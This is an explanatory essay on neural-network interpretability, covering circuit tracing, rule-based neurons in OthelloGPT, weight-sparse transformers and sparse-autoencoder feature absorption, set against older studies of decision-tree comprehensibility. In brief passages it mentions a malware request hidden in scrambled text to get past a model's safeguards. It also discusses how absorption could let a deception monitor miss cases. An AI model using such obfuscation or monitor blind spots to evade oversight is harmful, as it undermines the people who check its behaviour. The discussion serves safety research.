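In a skewer, the rook attacks the king, which has to move and expose the piece behind it. A chess player who knows the term can read the whole table without opening the lower trees, and can open one when an answer seems doubtful.

The table is also a decision list, so a single line still doesn't give a sufficient reason. "White can't win because Black controls the promotion square" holds only if White can't safely capture the rook. The line omits that condition, but the table is structured so that a chess player can fill it in from their own knowledge.

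Shapiro compared this solution with 50 single trees that used the same basic tests without the sub-problems. The single trees were also perfectly accurate and averaged only 95.6 nodes, but he judged them much harder to understand. He didn't test this on independent readers. His best evidence comes from correcting an earlier version of the nine trees, which made 15 mistakes. The program printed its questions and answers at each step, and he and his colleagues fixed all 15 in under two hours. Errors of similar subtlety had previously taken about 20 times as long to fix.

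Another experiment suggests that the division into sub-problems itself contained knowledge. The structured solution needed only 61 training examples. When Shapiro used the same examples to train 66 trees without the sub-problems, they were right about 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent for answering "won" for every position. A completely correct tree without the structure needed about 175 examples. The expert's outline therefore reduced the number of examples needed, and someone given only the individual tests would not have that outline.

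Even so, the program sometimes reached the right answer for a reason no expert would give. In one position, White's king is in the corner, already checkmated. The expert had supplied a test for checkmate, but the learning program left it out because other tests happened to cover the same positions. The trees therefore classified this position as not won on the ground that the king was delaying the pawn by standing on the promotion square. Shapiro considered this a serious fault in a system meant to explain its decisions, and proposed letting experts require that certain tests appear.

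Twelve years or more after the thesis, however, Gaines found the nine small trees fairly hard to understand, and incomprehensible when combined into one. He rewrote the solution in a notation that starts with a general rule, such as "White wins", and then branches into exceptions that list the conditions that prevent a win. His program also learned a solution directly from the data, without the expert's sub-problems, and he judged it about as simple as the structured one. If he is right, some of the difficulty came from the tree notation. But like Shapiro, he relied on his own judgement of what was comprehensible, and he left some of the rarer exceptions for chess experts to examine.

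His program also started with the 36 tests that Shapiro and the chess experts had devised, including whether the kings stand in opposition and whether the rook can renew an attack. Each of these concepts takes some effort to learn, but chess players already knew many of them. A program given only the squares of the four pieces would have had to construct its own concepts, and these might not have matched any that chess players use.

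## Do readable neural features add up to an understood network?

Shapiro's nine chess trees made sense together because an expert had first divided the problem into named questions. A neural network comes with no such outline, so researchers who have labelled its parts still have to find out which parts matter for a particular behaviour and how they affect one another.

### How circuit tracing works

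In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which describes a method for doing this. The method works on transformers, the standard design for language models, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) use neurons to process the information at each token. The method replaces these neurons with features because its designers think many neurons mix unrelated meanings, a view that Cammarata now disputes.

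The researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity at one point, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to match the real outputs while keeping few features active. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

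Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. The researchers tested this on a smaller research model with 18 layers, and the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or was at least 80 per cent confident, so the figure excludes the easiest cases.

To study a single prompt, they then add error terms to the replacement to make up for what the features miss. If the real MLP outputs 10 and the features account for 8, the error term is 2. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee the match.

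Next comes the attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from a feature s to a feature t is

effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A feature that receives 3 from one source and −1 from another has an input of 2. The sum is this simple only because the researchers have fixed the attention patterns.

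Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

Finally, they suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph implies. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

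### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

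When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would be unlikely to give California's capital, so this is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. The experiment doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer.

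The results for arithmetic are less predictable. To add 36 and 59, the model works out the approximate size of the answer along one set of paths and its last digit along another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the 9 should then give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separates the two sets of paths, but a reader can't use it to predict exactly what happens when features on one of them are suppressed.

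### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues had the rough impression that the method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even in those they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms are one reason. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader can see that an error term influenced the answer but not what produced it or what it represents. In one test, the researchers hid a request for malware in text with scrambled letters and capitals. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. This is a serious gap for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, and a transcoder trained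 on ordinary text is likely to do badly on them.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it chose B because a feature marked B as the correct answer. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

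The graph also omits inactive features, which may be needed to explain an answer. Decision lists have a similar problem, since part of the reason for a prediction may be that an earlier line did not apply. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them, so explaining why the model made up an answer may require knowing what kept those features off. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, but with tens of millions of candidates, it is hard to know which to suspect.

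Even where the graph is complete, the replacement may reach the same result through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the corrected replacement and the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but they diverged considerably over further layers, as in the imagined chain of 50 slightly inaccurate parts.

The labels can also be wrong. Researchers tested addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had mislabelled some by looking at examples of text. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most features can't be tested this way, because a concept like "harmful request" has no complete list of cases.

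### Decision trees fitted to neurons

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to describe the neurons of a transformer. The network, OthelloGPT, has 25 million parameters and learned from random games of the board game Othello, without being given the rules, to predict legal moves with over 99 per cent accuracy. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own.

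For each neuron, the researchers trained a tree to predict its activity from 320 facts about the game. These covered who held each square, the last move and the discs it flipped. No path had more than four tests. The paths that led to high activity became rules for when the neuron fires. One rule might require that C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is the player's own, which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

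In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45 per cent. The trees did better than simple linear models and RIPPER, an established program for learning rules. Singh and colleagues suspect that most of the other neurons take part in computations that are more spread out or don't follow rules. Some may follow longer rules, since a tree with four levels can't capture a rule with five conditions.

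They then replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Performance dropped sharply when they instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activity. This is close to the stronger test proposed earlier for Goodfire's neuron descriptions, and the trees passed it. But the remaining neurons and the attention layers worked as before, so the result was a network with many readable parts, not a set of rules for playing Othello.

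A narrower experiment tested whether the rules identified what each neuron was for. For each playable square, the researchers chose a pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where another pattern did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board.

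| Effect of switching off the matching neurons | Legal by the matching pattern | Legal by another pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability falls below 5% of its original value | 23.9% of cases | 4.0% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

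The five- to tenfold stronger effect reported in the abstract fits the last two rows. The average fall was only twice as large, and the contrast was weaker when the researchers included the 12 squares near the centre. The rules identify neurons that matter for particular patterns. But in about two-thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must support the same prediction.

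Nobody could take in 913 trees at once, any more than they could follow a random forest. Singh and colleagues partly address this with a tool that takes a pattern on the board and finds the neurons that respond to it, so a reader can study one pattern at a time. The reader has to know which patterns to look for. This is easy in Othello because its rules are known, but most of what a language model does has no such rules.

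### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

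They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of quoted text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, software removed as much of the network as it could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well overall. These circuits were enough to do the tasks, and removing them from an otherwise intact network severely damaged performance.

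The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The researchers used their understanding of a circuit for closing lists to predict the network's mistakes. The circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another, and therefore needs two closing brackets, by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and an average above 0.15 means "nested". After ten tokens, a list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, so the network correctly classifies it as nested. After 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, so the network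 wrongly treats the list as flat.

Gao and colleagues found that the real network did make this mistake on long lists. They could also cause the opposite error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. Long lists also misled ordinary transformers of similar ability. People who had read the explanation could predict which unfamiliar inputs would cause errors, which they couldn't have done from a list of labels.

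The researchers studied only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. For the same capability, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary one. Removing more weights makes a model of a given size easier to interpret but less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most advanced models.

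The components of a small circuit also connect to the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses only 9. The others may matter for different tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But it notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so knowing its role in one task doesn't show its role in another.

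To apply the approach to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, and a way to translate between the two models' activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. Changing a second feature, for lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, so it is unclear whether this would work on a large one.

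### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Software for finding circuits usually looks for a small set of neurons that can produce a behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined how hard it is to decide whether any set of neurons within a given size limit reproduces a network's output on one input when the rest are removed. This problem is NP-complete, like deciding whether a decision list's prediction can change. It is believed to be harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

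Finding neurons that respond to a concept is much easier than finding the smallest combination of parts that explains a behaviour. Researchers only have to check which neurons are active on every example of the concept and inactive on a set of other inputs. They could therefore label many parts of a network quickly and still have no efficient way to find that smallest combination.

Removing one part at a time works for the paths of decision trees but works less well for circuits, because neurons can cancel each other out. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to a total and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the total, so a search that tries one neuron at a time would keep both, even though removing both would leave the total unchanged.

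Adolfi and colleagues therefore propose the easier goal of finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. Such a circuit exists because removing neurons one after another must eventually change the output, unless the network would give the same output with no neurons at all. The neuron whose removal first changes the output is essential to the circuit that was there just before. That circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons, just as a tree's path can contain unnecessary tests. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular program for finding circuits is well suited to this easier problem, which would explain why it often gives useful results that aren't minimal.

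The hardness results describe the worst case among all possible networks, and a trained network may have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, although they think the evidence so far is against it. Their proofs are for multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units, and apply to transformers to the extent that transformers contain such layers. Searching among a few large components instead of single neurons would be a smaller problem. Researchers could also still find a good circuit by luck or clever guessing. The circuits in the sparse transformers came from an imperfect search, and the researchers removed some leftover nodes by hand.

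### Many circuits in one small network

If a search finds a circuit that works, there may be others that work just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to check every possibility, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found 85 different circuits that gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose result depended on the gates before it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 readings that fitted its activity, for a total of about 45,500.

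One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its value is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. Someone who counts any value above 0.5 as "on" will call the neuron an OR gate, while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an AND gate. Both readings fit, but "this neuron adds its inputs" is more informative than either. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from insisting on yes-or-no features. Yes-or-no features would also misdescribe the list-closing circuit, which uses the strength of a signal to represent how deeply a list is nested.

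Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms and looked for them in the network. One computes "A or B, but not both", and the other "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 ways to match these algorithms to the network's activity, including some for each algorithm. In every match, changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activity. Interventions are the standard way to rule out plausible but false explanations, but here they didn't show which algorithm the network used.

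They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is broad, because two such explanations can both be true. The lender in the first section has two sufficient reasons to give a loan to an applicant with savings, a job and no debt, and both are true. Similarly, 85 circuits can each be enough to compute "exclusive or". They conflict when someone claims that one of them is how the network computes it.

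The experiments mostly involved tiny networks and simple logic. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in those with five. It fell as a single network had to learn more logic functions, up to about four. Language models learn many tasks, so explanations of them might be less ambiguous than these results suggest. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in large models should show why.

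There are signs of the Rashomon effect in language models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which a standard method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) applies the term to cases where several circuit descriptions exist for one behaviour. Here, though, the competing accounts all describe one existing network, and the person explaining it wants to know which is true.

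Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. Someone who only wants to correct the answer about Texas can use whichever circuit works. Finding one working circuit isn't enough for a safety guarantee, because a second circuit could still produce the behaviour after engineers disable the first.

### Large models and long behaviours

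In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and they list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems. Long outputs add to the difficulty because an attribution graph explains only one token. Explaining a thousand-token answer would require a thousand graphs and some account of how they fit together.

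Agents are even harder to interpret because they act in many steps and respond to the results. Most successful circuit studies use short, fixed prompts that differ in one respect. If researchers replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome, they can look for the components responsible for the change. In the study of web agents by Aghzal and colleagues, any two steps could differ in the page, the task and the earlier actions.

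They tried to make matching pairs by taking the valid action the model had chosen and deleting it from the list of options. The model invented an action in only 38 per cent of these cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. Other experiments showed that the list influenced the model's choice, but not which property of the list led it to invent an action.

Disturbing single components was also misleading. When Aghzal and colleagues amplified one layer's output tenfold, the model produced invalid actions made of meaningless characters. Without this change, its invalid actions were sensible phrases, such as "Search make, model, or keyword", for search boxes that the page didn't have. Amplifying the layer therefore caused a different kind of error from the one they were trying to explain.

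## Does a smaller explanation mean a better understood one?

Circuit-finding software searches for small circuits, and OpenAI's researchers removed most of a network's connections to make it readable. Both approaches rely on the assumption that people understand smaller explanations better. Researchers who worked with trees and rules often assumed the same, and counted leaves or conditions instead of testing readers. The few who did test readers found that size matters, but so do several things that these counts don't measure.

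### Reading small trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked people 98 questions about decision trees that had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered every question and the other 17 only classified animals. In the harder tasks, people worked out which facts about an animal would have to change to put it in a different class, or looked for a property that is unusual in its class, such as a bird that can't fly.

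The 52 people also rated how hard 11 trees were to understand. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation with tree depth was only 0.57. Two measures the researchers designed, which add up the lengths of all the paths or the number of branches along them, had correlations of 0.74 and 0.90. So for small trees, the number of leaves best predicted how hard people said a tree was.

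Leaf count predicted how long people took less well, because their time depended most on how far down the tree they had to look for the answer. When people classified animals, going one level deeper made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves also slowed them down, but mainly when the answer wasn't near the top. The number of leaves mattered more when people searched for unusual properties, because they had to scan the whole tree. It therefore makes sense to use leaf count for questions about a whole model and path length for questions about a single case.

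Size had little effect on whether people got the answer right. They classified 97.6 per cent of the animals correctly, and Piltaver and colleagues attributed the remaining mistakes to random slips. If comprehensibility means applying a model correctly, the larger trees were as comprehensible as the smaller ones but took longer to use. The task and the reader made a much bigger difference. In the search for unusual properties, data mining experts were right 89 per cent of the time and students 64 per cent.

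None of the trees had an average rating as high as "difficult to comprehend", and the researchers warn against extending their results to large trees. Leaf count may be useful for comparing a 4-leaf tree with a 10-leaf one but not for comparing trees with 10,000 and 20,000 leaves, since nobody could take in either.

### The same model in another form

Piltaver and colleagues also showed people two trees side by side and asked which was more comprehensible. An average rating of 3 would mean everyone found the first tree much more comprehensible, and 0 would mean no difference overall.

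| First tree | Second tree | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn as a diagram | Written as plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Orderly layout | Random layout | 0.56 |

Only the second row compares trees of different sizes. Drawing the tree instead of printing it as text had a larger effect than removing six leaves. Habit may explain part of this, because the participants had used the same style of diagram throughout the survey.

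*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees and rules with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid with a conclusion for each. The business students who took part were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables. They had never used any of these formats, so tables may just be the easiest to pick up. A full table for the lender's policy would be the largest of the three by count, with eight rows compared with five leaves in the tree and two rules plus a default in the rule set. However, merging rows can often shorten a table.

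### Rules that introduce new concepts

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), online workers used rule sets to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed a practice test and stayed focused.

Some rule sets had 2 rules and others had 5 or 10. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, such as "calm, or sleepy and cold". A rule set can repeat the whole combination each time or define it once under a name.

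Each extra concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, while each extra rule added about 1 second. Going from one concept to five added over 20 seconds, and going from 2 rules to 10 added about 10 seconds. The effect of extra rules was statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and none of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time.

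Giving the concepts names also slowed people down, by about 8 seconds in the food setting and 13 in the medical one. The researchers had expected names to help, they write in a longer account of the study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

The experiment's design suggests why. Readers had to work through every concept to find the right answer, but they could skip rules that didn't apply. An extra concept therefore added a step, much like an extra level in a tree, while an extra rule mostly added text to scan. Readers also had little chance to benefit from the names, because each appeared only twice in the rules and the next question was about a different alien. By contrast, chess players already knew the word "skewer" in Shapiro's trees. Lage and colleagues suggest testing concepts that are more familiar or used more often in the rules, and they cite an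 earlier study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

The wider evidence on size is mixed. Lage and colleagues cite one study in which people found longer models harder to follow when predicting house prices, and another in which more complete explanations helped people form an accurate idea of how a recommendation system worked. They also cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson as evidence that larger models can be easier to interpret, but Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand. People also sometimes prefer longer rules, but preferring a rule doesn't show that they can use it.

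Size is therefore a fair proxy for the effort of reading a small tree, but a poor one for comparing different formats or readers. It fails more clearly as a proxy in neural networks, where researchers have used it as a training target.

### How sparse autoencoders trade error for size

A basic sparse autoencoder learns by making the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

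Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and h₁ to hₙ are the strengths of the n features, each zero or positive. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the reconstruction is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

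Suppose an exact reconstruction needs feature A at strength 2 and feature B at strength 0.3, and their arrows are at right angles. Leaving out B adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.3λ. If λ is 0.1, the penalty falls by only 0.03, so B stays active. If λ is 1, the penalty falls by 0.3, which outweighs the added error, so B disappears. A heavier penalty gives a shorter list of active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

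Researchers usually call a new autoencoder better if it has a lower reconstruction error with the same number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out a flaw in this standard in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one feature active at a time. It would have a separate feature for every state of the model, like a decision tree with a separate leaf for every possible case, and nobody would learn anything from it.

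### How "snake" can take over from "starts with S"

The penalty can also change what features mean. A language model might represent "starts with S" by an arrow s and "snake" by an arrow k, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If we ignore everything else about the words, the model's activity is s when it reads "sun" and s + k when it reads "snake".

A person would want one autoencoder feature for each arrow. Both would then be active on "snake" at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But the autoencoder can do better by turning the arrow of its "snake" feature to point along s + k. This feature alone, at a strength of √2 or about 1.41, then reconstructs "snake" perfectly. The "starts with S" feature has to switch off, which it can do by calculating

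ReLU(amount of s − amount of k)

This gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake".

| | Separate features | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "sun" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Active on "snake" | "starts with S" and "snake" | "snake" only |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on "snake" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

This is purely an improvement by the usual standard, because the error is still zero and "snake" needs one active feature instead of two. But the general feature now means "starts with S, unless the word is snake". Someone who looks at the words that activate it will see "sun", "sand" and "sofa" and label it "starts with S". A decision list also puts exceptions before a general rule, but the reader can see those exceptions in the list.

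Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They reproduced it with four artificial features. An autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only with another, as "snake" occurs only with "starts with S", the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

They also found a real case in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature was active on most of the words they tried that start with S, but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's arrow pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction. But the feature was about five times as strong on this word as the general feature normally is, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S".

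To check that the model used this information, the researchers had it name the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" feature harmed the answer far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's arrow, switching off the feature no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in autoencoders with fewer active features and in those with more features in total. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly replaces it.

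This evidence is about spelling, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a method for learning hierarchical features, still uses first letters to measure absorption. Researchers can list every word on which a spelling feature should be active, but nobody has a similar list for "deception". If a specific feature such as "flattering a customer" absorbed part of a "deception" feature, a monitor that tracked only the general feature would miss those cases. Absorption may also help explain why DeepMind's simple probes detected harmful intent better than sparse autoencoders did. In the spelling experiments, no autoencoder feature performed as well as a simple probe either.

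Common tests of feature descriptions can easily miss the problem. The test Karvonen and colleagues use resembles the easier test of Goodfire's neuron descriptions, in which an AI model only has to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. Random text seldom contains the word "snake", so the description "starts with S" could score very well.

### Do better sparsity scores bring better features?

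Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and gave them eight kinds of test. Designs with lower error for the same number of active features did not reliably do better on the other tests.

The clearest example was the Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features at several levels at once. In the usual range of sparsity, it had a higher reconstruction error than two of the main competing designs. But it had the least absorption and did best on several other tests, including RAVEL, which checks whether changing features can alter one fact and leave related facts alone, for example by making a model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

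The best number of active features also depended on the test. Using fewer often made individual features easier to describe, while using more reduced reconstruction error and absorption and improved results on RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active features as a compromise. Enlarging the dictionary (the full set of features an autoencoder can use) generally improved both the descriptions and the reconstruction, but it made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka, where the change was minor.

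The tests may be at fault when a better sparsity score brings no other benefit. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Both switch off features linked to one concept and check whether classifiers for other concepts still work. With 500 features switched off, autoencoders scored worse on both tests the longer they trained.

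Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four versions, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Researchers can therefore measure reconstruction precisely but have only rough measures of most of what they want from features. Machine learning researchers had earlier put accuracy ahead of comprehensibility because they could likewise measure accuracy more precisely.

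The audit also affects how to read *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), which reports a way to improve the trade-off between sparsity and error. One family of autoencoders improved substantially on RAVEL and on a concept-detection test. Another improved on the two tests that Chanin later rejected but got worse on RAVEL, so its apparent gains may mean little.

The case against using sparsity to measure quality is therefore weaker than SAEBench first suggested, but it still holds. The RAVEL score for separating facts was among the more reliable measures in the audit. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, because it is meant to diagnose a specific fault, not to measure overall quality. The experiments on "short" don't depend on any benchmark.

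### The shortest description that is faithful enough

A count of active features leaves out the size of the dictionary. Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down, can include both. Picking one feature out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, because 16 yes-or-no choices have 65,536 possible outcomes. An autoencoder with a separate feature for every state of the model would gain nothing by this measure, since identifying the active feature would take as many bits as identifying the model's state. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applied description length to sparse autoencoders.

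Gauderis and colleagues use it for explanations of networks in general, and theirs is the best defence of size as a guide. They start from a standard formula for choosing a model of some data:

total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

The second term is short if the model predicts the data well, because only its errors need correcting. Gauderis and colleagues then put the network's behaviour in the place of the data, and the explanation in the place of the model:

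total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The first term measures the explanation's complexity. The second measures how unfaithful it is.

For the lender's policy, suppose each condition in an explanation takes 3 bits to encode. Each correction also takes 3 bits, which is enough to identify one of the eight possible applicants.

| Explanation | Explanation length | Corrections | Total |
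|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 bits | 3 applicants, 9 bits | 9 bits |
| Approve anyone with savings | 3 bits | 1 applicant, 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Approve anyone with savings, or with a job and no unpaid debt | 9 bits | none | 9 bits |

The second explanation has the lowest total, even though it is wrong about one applicant. Tolerating a few errors is sensible when data are noisy, because some of them are accidents that a good model shouldn't try to explain. But researchers have the exact network, so every correction is a fact about it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, rather than minimising the total. If the lender's explanation has to be right about everyone, this method selects the third one. If it may be wrong about one applicant, the method selects the second, and if it may be wrong about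 three, it selects "approve everyone", which has a length of zero.

Absorption can count as a fault when features are judged by description length. Accurate descriptions of the absorbed features would be "starts with S, except for snake" and "snake, which also starts with S", while the separate features need only "starts with S" and "snake". The sparsity penalty, however, favours the absorbed version.

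That result depends on how researchers measure faithfulness. Suppose "snake" makes up one in 10,000 of the words that start with S, and researchers require 99.9 per cent accuracy averaged over ordinary text. The false label "starts with S" passes, and it is shorter than the true one, so the criterion selects it. Gauderis and colleagues let the user decide which inputs count. For a safety check, the user would have to think of the rare cases and include them.

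### Do bits measure human effort?

Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into representation cost and interpretation cost. Representation cost covers the network's parts and the connections between them. Splitting a complicated part into simple ones makes each part shorter to describe but adds connections. A computer can calculate representation cost and search for ways to reduce it. Interpretation cost is the difficulty of relating the parts to ideas the reader already has, and it varies from person to person.

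Shortening an explanation can make it harder to understand if the new parts are compact but unlike any human concept. The authors acknowledge that a concise description "is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret". They prove that compression still improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to the structures people find easier. But choosing such a code requires knowing what people find easier, which the reading experiments were trying to find out.

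In some cases in those experiments, the effort needed to understand a tree changed even though its logic stayed the same. For example, people found a tree clearly less comprehensible when meaningless names replaced its meaningful ones. Gauderis and colleagues could include this effect in interpretation cost, but they have no general way to calculate it.

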